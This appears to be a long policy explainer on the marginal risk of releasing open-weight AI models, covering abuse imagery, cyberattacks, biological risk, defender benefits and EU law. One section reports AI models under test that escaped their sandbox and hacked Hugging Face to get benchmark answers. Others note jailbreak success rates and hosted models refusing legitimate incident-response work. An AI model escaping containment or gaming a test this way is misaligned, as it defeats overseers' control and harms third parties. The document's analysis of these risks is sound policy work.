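4. They couldn't get the same help elsewhere.
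5. Defences don't absorb the difference.

If all five hold, the release has a positive marginal risk, which is the expected harm with the release minus the expected harm without it:

marginal risk = E(harm | release) − E(harm | no release)

Expected harm is the sum of the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. If fraudsters would steal $100 million next year without a certain release and $104 million with it, the release's marginal risk is the $4 million difference. The fraudsters might use the new model in thefts worth $30 million, but they would have carried out $26 million of those with other tools. A count of crimes involving a model can therefore greatly overstate what its release added. Marginal risk can be negative if the release helps defenders more than attackers.

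### Testing the premises

Publishing weights widens access, though the largest models need expensive hardware. Criminals can get around that by stealing computing power. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over other people's exposed models, then used those models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Copies without safeguards are also easy to find. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as lacking safeguards in July 2026.

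Many people intend harm. In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking activity. *Can AI Make Anyone a Hacker?* (Raj, 2026) reports that the share of these users Anthropic rated medium or high risk rose from 33% to 56% in a year. All of them used a closed model whose provider could monitor them, so similar people probably also use models that nobody monitors.

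It is harder to establish that a model gives criminals real help than to establish what the model can do. A laboratory test can show that a model can write an attack or explain a procedure, but not that a criminal used the result or needed it.

Most of the disagreement is about what attackers could get without open models. Google found that Xanthorox, a malicious service whose sellers claimed it was an independent model, actually relied on jailbroken commercial services. This suggests that closed models are good enough for a lot of crime. The sellers' false claim also suggests that criminals want a private model. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that privacy is what matters. In Saxe's view, no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but private AI agents could transform it by helping with many tasks at once.

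Some defences work no matter who has the weights. A spam filter can stop a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, and a patch blocks an attack from either. Controls on access, however, do depend on who has the weights. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* argues that nearly all the defences proposed in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, assume that bad actors won't have the weights.

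### The six-step assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned these questions into a six-step assessment, borrowing from how security engineers analyse threats. They applied it to two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Altered sexual images of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Threat: who would do what, and with which resources? | Hackers, from individuals to state-backed groups, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups make images of acquaintances and public figures |
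| Existing risk: how much harm happens without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools and need only one flaw | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
| Existing defences: what already limits the harm? | Layered security, defenders' own scanning, rewards for reporting flaws | Platforms remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns |
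| Evidence of added risk: what do open models change? | No known case of attackers succeeding with open models | Non-experts can make images of specific people; several documented cases |
| Ease of defence: can society adapt? | Defenders can use AI too, and have better access to their own systems | Stopping the general models is infeasible, but removing specially tailored ones is not |
| Assumptions: what could change the answer? | Defenders keep better tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

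Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for altered images. An attacker can remove an open model's safeguards in either case, but that alone doesn't determine how much harm releasing the model adds.

They also checked seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found that six had gaps. The one on biological weapons at least partly covered the threat and existing defences but left out the other four steps. A study with gaps can't show on its own that open models increased the risk, though its findings may still be correct. The checklist also helps explain why experts failed to address each other's arguments. One researcher might show that a model gives accurate information about a dangerous virus, while another points out that the same information is on the internet.

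The assessment isn't enough to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't compare the benefits of a release with its risks and can't cover threats that nobody has thought of.

The US government took a similar approach that year. An executive order had required the Commerce Department to report on the benefits and risks of open-weight models, and the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published its recommendations on 30 July. NTIA (2024) considered restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring the risks, and promoting openness. It recommended against restrictions "at this time" because it found that the evidence did not yet justify them. It advised the government to collect evidence and stay able to respond quickly if specific risks appeared.

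Developers have since supplied little of that evidence. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one followed all four evaluation practices they recommend for such models, and most followed none.

Even a good comparison made at release can go out of date. Tse and colleagues point out that stronger reasoning makes misuse more practical if a model is still easy to jailbreak, as DeepSeek-R1 was. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so they may behave more safely for testers than for other users.

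### Sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults

The evidence of actual harm is strongest for sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that tracks such material worldwide, assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. IWF put 65% of the AI videos in its most extreme category, compared with 43% of the other criminal videos it saw.

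Offenders who create child sexual abuse imagery prefer open-source AI, which makes the case against openness unusually direct. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls these systems offenders' "tool of choice" because they run privately and have no effective moderation. On some dark web forums, members advise each other against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear that the company could trace them. Some forums ban people who try to use such services. In December 2025, IWF examined one forum that offered 202 custom models, including some that depict identified victims of past abuse.

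It is harder to say how much open models have increased the total. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% rise in AI material from 2024 to 2025, which implies about 7,000 items in 2024, nearly all still images. The number of still images must then have fallen by about a third in 2025, while the number of videos rose sharply. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* suggests that the spread of open-source video models may have contributed to the rise in videos, and some offenders may have switched from images to video. It also cautions that the count depends on where analysts look and what the public reports.

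IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images of child sexual abuse in the first half of 2026, about 40% more than in all of 2025, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). These totals do not separate material made with open models from the rest. AI material remains a small share of the child abuse imagery that IWF handles, but that does not lessen the harm to survivors whose old photographs are turned into new images.

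Closed services have contributed to misuse too. In January 2026, British regulators were investigating Elon Musk's social network X over images generated by its chatbot Grok, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs* (2026). A closed service built into a social network can put image generation in front of millions of people who would never install a model, but its owner keeps the controls that developers of open models give up.

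For fake sexual images of adults, Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion still seems right. People could make such images long before open models, but making a convincing one of a particular person took more skill. In June 2026 the publication Transformer reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude images of senior US political figures. A hub can take down tools like these, which have little legitimate use, without removing the general image models they are built on.

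Many incidents can't be attributed specifically to open or closed models. In South Korea in 2024, people made thousands of sexual deepfakes and shared them on Telegram, affecting more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. IWF reports that over 80% of the people arrested were teenagers. The case shows how many people will make such images once the tools are easy to use, but not how many of them needed an open model.

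### Cyberattacks

Researchers have linked open models to real attacks. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that hacking groups affiliated with the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek and other open models, according to CybersecAsia's *Chinese state-linked groups more than doubled cyberattacks using inexpensive open-source AI* (2026). These experienced hackers used the models for routine reconnaissance and to develop more sophisticated malware.

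The doubling is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show that AI was the cause. A group with more funding might have adopted AI and attacked more targets at the same time. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers couldn't always identify the model. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so some of the hackers may never have downloaded any weights. Still, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no successful attacks of this kind in early 2024, and TeamT5's findings make the earlier assessment of low risk harder to defend.

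Laboratory tests give another reason to revisit that verdict. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models they tested. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Anthropic sells a competing product, but its finding about exploits is consistent with the government test results from the same period. These results show what an attacker could do with GLM-5.3, but they aren't evidence that anyone has done it.

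Blanco also cites Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects. Lambert observed that by 6 October 2026, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is evidence against predictions of an immediate wave of disasters, but a month is a short time, and victims usually see the malware, not the model that helped write it.

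Attackers also make heavy use of closed models. Google describes a family of malware that experimented with requesting code from Google's own Gemini. Saxe notes that Anthropic has documented hackers directing semi-autonomous agents, including in what it called the first AI-orchestrated espionage campaign. The security company CrowdStrike found that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, according to Transmit Security, which sells security products. This is weak evidence about what criminals use, because people mention famous products for many reasons. But a hosted service is easier to start using than a model that needs a rack of expensive chips.

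Misuse of a closed model can go unnoticed. Kapoor and colleagues observe that a request to find a flaw in some code looks much the same whether it comes from an attacker or from the engineer who maintains the code. A provider that blocked every such request would lose many honest customers. Open models give the most additional help to attackers whose activity a closed model's provider would eventually recognise, such as a group that runs the same attack against hundreds of companies.

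The marginal risk of skilled hackers misusing the newest open models is probably well above what Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024. They assumed that defenders would continue to have better tools than attackers and that more capable models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Both assumptions now need checking with each major release.

### Biological weapons

The biological case relies much more on laboratory evidence. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which language models did not give people significantly better access to the information needed for a biological attack than the internet alone did. They add that information may not be the main obstacle, since an attacker must also get materials and build a working weapon.

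Those studies tested models that are now very old, so their reassuring results don't apply to current ones. In OpenAI's more recent worst-case test of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues measured the model's scores rather than what people could do in a laboratory with its help. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* treats the earlier worries about biology as more hypothetical than the current ones about hacking.

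A hypothetical danger can still be a large marginal risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of an attack that kills ten million people from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. Expected deaths rise by 100 a year, yet in almost every year there would be no attack and nobody would be hurt. Incident records are useful for measuring fraud, where there are many cases to count, but they are little help in estimating the risk of rare catastrophes.

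Researchers would learn more by giving novices realistic laboratory tasks and letting some use an altered open model, some a protected closed model and others only a search engine. If all three groups got stuck at the same practical step, better answers from the open model would add little risk. If only the group using the open model got past that step, the 2024 findings would no longer be reassuring.

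### Fraud and influence campaigns

Fraud depends less on AI than the other harms do. Criminals sent convincing emails and invented false identities long before language models, and banks and email providers have defences that don't depend on how a message was written. A model can still make each attempt cheaper and more personal. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 cost about half as much to run as leading closed models and could make it easier for hackers to automate and personalise their attacks. This is a reasonable expectation, but it isn't evidence that an open model has increased fraud losses.

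The clearer examples involve closed services. Google found groups using AI to research targets faster and to build rapport with victims before deceiving them. According to HEAL Security's *OpenAI Confirms that Chinese Hackers Used ChatGPT to Launch Cyberattacks*, OpenAI disclosed in February 2026 that someone associated with Chinese law enforcement had used ChatGPT to plan and document covert influence operations whose targets included dissidents and foreign officials.

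OpenAI could report this because the activity took place on its own service. Privately run copies of open models leave no such record, so the published cases underrepresent their misuse. Suppose 100 gangs use closed models and 100 use open ones, and investigators discover 20 of the gangs using closed models but only two of those using open ones. The published cases would make closed models look ten times as popular with criminals. This bias affects every kind of misuse, but it matters most here because there is so little direct evidence about open models.

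Open models probably add little risk of simple scams, because scammers can already use older tools and existing defences already counter much of the threat. They could add more risk in long, tailored conversations with many victims at once, where cheap models replace the labour that used to limit the number of targets. To find out, investigators would need to compare the profits or reach of similar groups with and without open models, which is difficult.

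### When ten small risks make a large one

A little arithmetic shows how quickly the small steps that Wallace and colleagues warn about can add up. Suppose that each of ten releases adds 5% to the risk that existed just before it. Every assessment finds an increase of only 5%, but the increases compound:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

After the ten releases, the risk is 63% higher than at the start. A rule that blocked any release adding more than 10% would have allowed all of them.

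Updating the baseline after each release can hide how much risk has accumulated. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. The tenth release in the example adds 5% to a post-AI baseline but brings the total to 63% above the original baseline. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. NTIA used a post-AI baseline in 2024 when it compared open-weight models with existing technologies, including closed models and smaller AI models.

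Some companies also adjust their safeguards to match their rivals'. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) describes policies that let a developer weaken its safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. Each company's decision may add little harm, but the least careful developer can set the standard for everyone. Özcan and colleagues similarly criticize OpenAI for judging its gpt-oss release against a "moving target" under its own internal framework, without outside oversight.

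*marginal risk is bs* also raises a moral objection, using the example of a hypothetical laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. That risk wouldn't become acceptable just because another laboratory was equally careless. The comparison works well when each developer adds a separate danger, as each laboratory does, but less well when a second developer publishes a model that gives attackers nothing they don't already have.

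The main reply to the moving-baseline objection is that refusing one release achieves little if an equivalent model is already public. If ten developers publish equally dangerous models, nearly all the added risk comes from the first release, and stopping the tenth would mostly inconvenience honest users.

The reply fails for the ten releases in the example, though, because each model is a little more dangerous than the last. Blocking only the tenth would leave the risk 55% above its starting level instead of 63%. A shared limit would do more. If developers agreed never to exceed the original risk by more than 30%, they would have to stop after the fifth release, with the risk up about 28%, because a sixth would raise the increase to 34%. But the limit would fail if one capable developer ignored it, and nobody can currently measure these risks to within the few per cent needed to enforce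 it.

Two models with the same overall score can pose different risks, because one may be much better at writing exploits or much cheaper to run. A developer can therefore publish a useful model with less added risk by weakening its ability to carry out attacks. According to Raj, Moonshot's modified version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81% on the company's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 90.5% for the original. The lower score is still high, and Moonshot measured it itself, but it shows that developers have options between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

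Lawfare takes the reply further, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". It recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, mainly by making government and company systems more secure. This is sensible, but even a few months' delay, like the lag AISI measured in July, gives software maintainers time to fix many flaws. Delay would achieve far less with image generators, because offenders already have capable ones that run on a laptop.

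## Does openness help defenders?

When a developer publishes a model that helps attackers, defenders get the same model, so the effect on security depends partly on what defenders do with it. The best-known argument that they benefit comes from open-source software. Linus's law, named after the creator of Linux, holds that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow". *Increased security through open source* (2008) develops this idea, arguing that users can check a program themselves or hire someone they trust, and that different users tend to notice different bugs. Users can also patch a bug without waiting for the maker, or remove parts they don't need. The paper cites evidence that open-source projects released patches almost twice as fast as closed ones.

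That evidence is old, and the argument depends on five steps. Someone has to look at the code, find the flaw and report it, then developers have to make a fix and users have to install it. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, the process would protect users from only about 33% of flaws (0.8⁵). Even if the first two steps always succeeded, the figure would be only 51% (0.8³).

### How well the chain works for source code

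*Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017), a book by a Linux kernel contributor, describes a case of intensive code review. The author posted an early patch, which went through so many rounds of review that there may never have been a chance to test it. But the author also asks how many reviewers will look at any particular piece of code, and how many are clever enough to find its bugs. Linux attracts far more reviewers than a small AI library does.

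More people working on code doesn't necessarily make it safer. *Vulnerability Detection in Open Source Software* (2022) cites a study in which files changed by nine or more developers were sixteen times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Those files may simply have been larger or more complicated. *The Popularity Hypothesis in Software Security* (2025) notes that popular packages often have more reported vulnerabilities. This could mean that their code is worse or that more people are searching it.

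*Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that flaws last an average of 847 to 1,473 days, depending on the package ecosystem. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found that developers took a median of 34 days to create a patch. The papers use different data, so one figure can't be subtracted from the other, but together they suggest that finding flaws takes much longer than writing patches.

AI is making the search for flaws much faster. Mejba, a personal blog and so a weak source, reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful auditing. Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm*, from a company that sells software security products, lists four AI programs that have found flaws in well-known projects such as OpenSSL and the Linux kernel. They have also found flaws in Microsoft's closed-source cloud services. Public code is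 easier for both attackers and defenders to search, but keeping code secret now protects it less than it used to.

Reporting a flaw publicly can help attackers. *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information* (2026) cites a study of how long attackers have to exploit a vulnerability. That window could open with the first public report of the problem, and it lasted more than 30 days for over half of vulnerabilities. Coordinated disclosure keeps the report private, but developers usually make the fix in public, sometimes before they announce the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new code to work out what was wrong. Ament and colleagues showed that GLM-5.3 could do this for Firefox.

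Fixes often come late. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,396 reports about Python packages. In that analysis, developers fixed about 41% of the flaws only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. The recent surge in AI-generated reports has made maintainers' queues even longer.

Users are slow to install fixes too. *A Fine-Grained Empirical Study of Upstream Security Events and Downstream Mitigation* (2026) examined projects that use packages from Maven, a system for sharing Java code. Of these projects, 78.2% had used Dependabot, a tool that proposes updates, at some point. But the tool was set up for routine version updates at the time in only 8.5% of the cases where a project adopted a fix. A 2024 industry review, cited in *Vulnerability Identification by Harnessing Inter-connected Multi-Source Information*,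 found that more than a third of codebases contained two flaws in the jQuery library with catalogue numbers from 2020.

The chain works best when one organisation controls most of it. Rose reports in the personal blog post *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that Mozilla used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150. Mozilla pays its developers and Firefox normally updates itself, whereas most open-source libraries have no paid developers and don't update automatically.

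### Weights need experiments

Nobody can audit weights by reading them, so researchers have to run the model. They can give it thousands of prompts and compare the answers, fine-tune it to see whether a safeguard survives, or record the numbers passing between its layers. If they suspect a pattern in these numbers makes the model refuse, they can suppress the pattern and check whether the refusals stop.

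A hosted service that returns only text allows the first of these but not the last. Tse and colleagues note that some research on interpretability (how models work inside) and alignment (making models behave as intended) needs direct access to a model's weights. That access also lets testers rehearse an attack with the tools a real attacker would use.

Kuo and colleagues needed model weights to attack fine-tuning defences, and CAISI used weights to check Z.ai's published scores. Repeating the whole training process takes the data and code as well.

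Experiments can still miss a backdoor if nobody tries its trigger. CISA suggests that developers train models in a publicly verifiable way, or on public data, so that others can be more confident the models have no backdoors.

The last two steps of the chain are much weaker for weights than for code. The developer has to train the model further, because there is no faulty line to correct, and then check that the training hasn't damaged something else. Then everyone who made a derivative has to repeat their own work on the new version. Tse and colleagues warn that one unresolved flaw in a popular base model could cause related failures in many applications at once.

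Research on a model's weights can still help even if it doesn't fix existing copies of the model, because developers can use the findings when they train the next one. But the findings may not apply to closed models, which have different designs and training.

Closed developers can arrange outside scrutiny when they want it. After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) brought in METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, to assess how the models had behaved and publish their findings. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted one of the models involved, an internal prototype, and restricted it from research access. That was a sensible precaution, but it means other researchers can't run the model to check the assessment.

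### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July incident is the best-documented case of an open-weight model helping a defender. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. It had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses for the public in order to measure their full ability. The models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems to obtain answers to the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and the internal prototype.

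Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or applications on the hub. Its monitoring system, which uses a language model to pick out important signals from the daily noise, had flagged the compromise.

Staff then had to work out what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports that most of the intruder's actions failed. The defenders therefore had to find the few steps that mattered among thousands that failed.

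Hugging Face's team first tried hosted models. Studying the log meant submitting real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The models, which Hugging Face later identified as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, refused a large part of the work. The team switched to GLM-5.2, which had been public for about a month, and ran it on its own machines. They used AI agents built on GLM-5.2 to reconstruct the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attack data, including the credentials in it, left the company's systems.

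For a week after the intrusion ended, nobody outside OpenAI knew that its models were responsible, and for much of that time OpenAI didn't know either. The later dates come from Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) and OpenAI's statement.

| July 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9–13 | OpenAI's models carry out the intrusion |
| 16 | Hugging Face discloses it without knowing who was behind it; OpenAI gets in touch to ask about it |
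| 19 | OpenAI traces suspicious activity on its own network to its hacking tests |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

### What the case supports

GLM-5.2 did useful defensive work that the hosted models had refused to do. Hugging Face credits it only with the analysis, although some news coverage credited it with stopping the attack. The company did not compare GLM-5.2 with a closed model whose safeguards had been relaxed for defenders. Such a model might have done the job as well or better.

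Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, concluded that defenders everywhere need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones", according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026). Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so his view is not neutral. The company's incident report is more careful. It says that the experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advises defenders to have a capable local model vetted and ready before an attack.

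The attacking models were closed, so the intrusion isn't evidence that publishing weights put Hugging Face in danger. It also shows that a developer's control over a closed model is limited by how well the developer contains and monitors it. But it provides little evidence about how dangerous open models are. GLM-5.2 was useful to the investigators because it would handle attack material, which also worried CAISI and SaferAI when they tested it.

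Hugging Face was also unusually well placed to help itself because its engineers run large models for a living. One reader commented under the disclosure that smaller teams might not have the hardware, and asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be enough. It's impossible to tell from this case. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) calls for tests of models' defensive value based on the experience of working security staff. Such tests would be more informative than a single incident.

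### Could vetted access do the same job?

A provider can relax its safeguards for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. By April it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding a model that was less likely to refuse security work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into the programme after the intrusion.

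Users outside such programmes have good reason to expect refusals. Helton (2026), in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, describes how Claude Code blocked a question in April about configuring Git, a common tool for managing code. The error message pointed to Anthropic's own vetting programme. The Stack quotes Anthropic admitting on 30 June that it had deliberately set its filters to block some requests it knew were probably harmless. Hugging Face's investigators may therefore have encountered safeguards that were working as designed.

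Anthropic later widened its scheme. Under the October rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the lowest tier covers incident response and malware analysis, and both organisations and individuals can apply. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, but even that is slow in an emergency, since the July intrusion lasted about four days. Defenders therefore have to apply before an incident, which is much the same advice Hugging Face gave about local models.

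Vetted access still differs from running a local model in two ways. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, so a log of stolen passwords would have to leave the victim's systems. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies, and it warns that approved users may still get some refusals. These conditions make it easier for the provider to catch misuse.

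Another approach gives defenders a model's results without giving them the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that reads a customer's code, reports vulnerabilities and suggests patches, but doesn't let the customer prompt Mythos 5 directly. This works well for routine scanning but seems less suited to an investigator who finds something strange in a log and wants to ask follow-up questions.

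Vetted access arranged in advance would probably have met most of the needs of a company in Hugging Face's position. A local model is still better when the evidence is too sensitive to share or the company hasn't applied for access beforehand.

### Private use and dependence on suppliers

Running a model locally is useful outside security too. Tse and colleagues point to organisations that can't let sensitive data leave their premises and to places without reliable internet. People can also adapt open weights to languages and specialised jobs that the original developer ignored.

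Open weights also give defenders a fallback if a supplier cuts them off. In June 2026 the Trump administration restricted access to Anthropic's newly released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), the administration was worried about Chinese access and about a way around Fable's safeguards that Amazon had found. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking it to reverse the decision. One expert who had seen Amazon's findings said they involved prompts for defensive work.

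The government lifted the controls, and Anthropic released the models again on 30 June with stronger safeguards against hacking. The Hugging Face intrusion began nine days later. A security team that relied on either model would have lost it for part of June and then got back a version more likely to refuse. The government couldn't have switched off a copy of GLM-5.2 already on the team's servers.

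It could, however, have prohibited American companies from using that copy. Sherman points out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the American ones that had refused. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors. Running a model locally doesn't remove a backdoor, but it does make it easier to stop data from leaving. Open weights also reduce dependence less than they seem to, because only a few companies publish models this capable. A defender can keep an old copy indefinitely but still needs one of those companies to make the next model.

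### When attackers gain more

Defenders benefit from a new model immediately if they can use it without waiting for anyone else. Hugging Face analysed its own log on its own machines and could act on the results that day. But finding a flaw in shared software protects nobody until the maintainer fixes it and users install the fix. An attacker who finds the same flaw needs only one user who hasn't installed the fix.

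The number of days that users are exposed to such a flaw is roughly:

days exposed = (find + fix + install) − attack − head start

The first three terms are the days defenders need for each step. "Attack" is how long attackers need to find and exploit the flaw once they have a similar model, and "head start" is how much earlier defenders got their model. A result of zero or less means the fix arrives in time.

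Suppose both sides need 10 days to find a flaw, and attackers need one more day to exploit it. The fix takes 34 days, the median mentioned earlier, and users take 30 days to install it. If a developer gives everyone the model at once, users are exposed for 10 + 34 + 30 − 11 = 63 days. If defenders get a similar model 120 days earlier, the fix is installed 57 days before the first attack. But if some users take a year to install it, they are exposed for 278 days even with that head start.

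All of these numbers except the 34 days are invented, but they show why the same release can help one group of users and hurt another. A developer could give maintainers a head start without keeping its model closed forever, by letting them use an open model for a few months before publishing the weights. Any head start is wasted if maintainers have no time to write patches, so funding them may improve security as much as a longer delay would.

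CISA wrote in 2024 that most security experts think publishing security tools that both sides can use has helped defenders more than attackers, many of whom would have obtained the tools anyway. That experience is a weaker guide to capable AI models, which can find new flaws and do much of the work of exploiting them. Attackers can also use a Chinese model without the legal approval that defenders may need. Still, prepared defenders can act quickly too, as Hugging Face did when it put GLM-5.2 to work about a month after the model's release.

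Low-cost automation changes the work of both attackers and defenders. An attacker can now try thousands of routes into a system and needs only a few to work, as in July, while the defender has to understand everything the attacker did. Without a capable model, a small security team would struggle to read 17,000 events before the attacker acted again. Open models matter most to defenders who face automated attacks and can't get or safely use a hosted model that will do this analysis.

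Defenders gain far less from openness in some other fields. A platform can study an open image generator to improve its detection of fake sexual images, but the person depicted can't use the model to remove an image that has already been shared.

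## What do current rules require of open developers?

As of December 2026, a company that publishes the weights of a very large model has binding duties in the European Union and in California. Most other people in open-source AI communities have few or none. No US federal statute requires developers to submit a model for testing before release, and China's binding rules on generative AI mainly cover services offered to the public.

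Legislators have mostly tied developers' duties to the computing power used in training, revenue or commercial activity, which regulators can measure more easily than danger. But a volunteer who removes a capable model's refusals and releases the result uses little computing power and may earn nothing, so these rules mostly don't cover such releases.

### What an open licence removes in the European Union

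The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems, such as recruitment tools, and for the general-purpose models inside them. The Act exempts systems released under a free and open-source licence unless they are high-risk, do something the Act prohibits or need transparency measures, for instance because they generate deepfakes.

Article 53 gives the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, four duties:

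1. Keep technical documentation for regulators.
2. Give information to companies that build the model into their own systems.
3. Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
4. Publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model as open source are exempt from the first two obligations. To qualify, they must license the model so that anyone may access, use, modify and distribute it, and publish its weights with information on its architecture and use. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory.

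The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines list licence terms that disqualify an open-weight model from the exemption, including a ban on commercial use and a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Kimi K3's licence would probably disqualify it, because large businesses that sell access to the model need a separate agreement with Moonshot. GLM-5.2's MIT licence would be acceptable. Both developers would have to provide a summary of their training data with or without the exemption, and K3's model card would not be enough because it doesn't identify the datasets.

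The Act covers both developers, although they are Chinese, because it applies to any provider that supplies a model to the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge.

The model duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025 proposed later dates for high-risk systems but did not change the starting date of the model duties.

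### When a model loses the exemption

The Act's open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk." The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations (single calculations), and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or reach.

A common rule of thumb for the training total is:

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

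Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token, which in many large models are a small fraction of the total. Training a model with 50 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just over the threshold. Training a model the size of the largest Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters, on 6 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the model would stay well below the threshold and keep the exemption.

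A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It can argue that the model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must meet all four of the ordinary duties and several more. It must test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders.

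The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply. Özcan and colleagues note that the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model, because they can't easily monitor these models after release. They report that Mistral was expected to follow the code. The code's commitment to protect a model's weights from theft ends when the developer publishes them.

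### Open-source stewards

The flaws in shared software described earlier fall under a different law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which makes manufacturers responsible for the security of digital products they sell in the EU. Volunteers who publish software without making money from it aren't manufacturers. But many commercial products depend on their work, so the Act creates a separate category, with lighter duties, for the organisations that support these volunteers.

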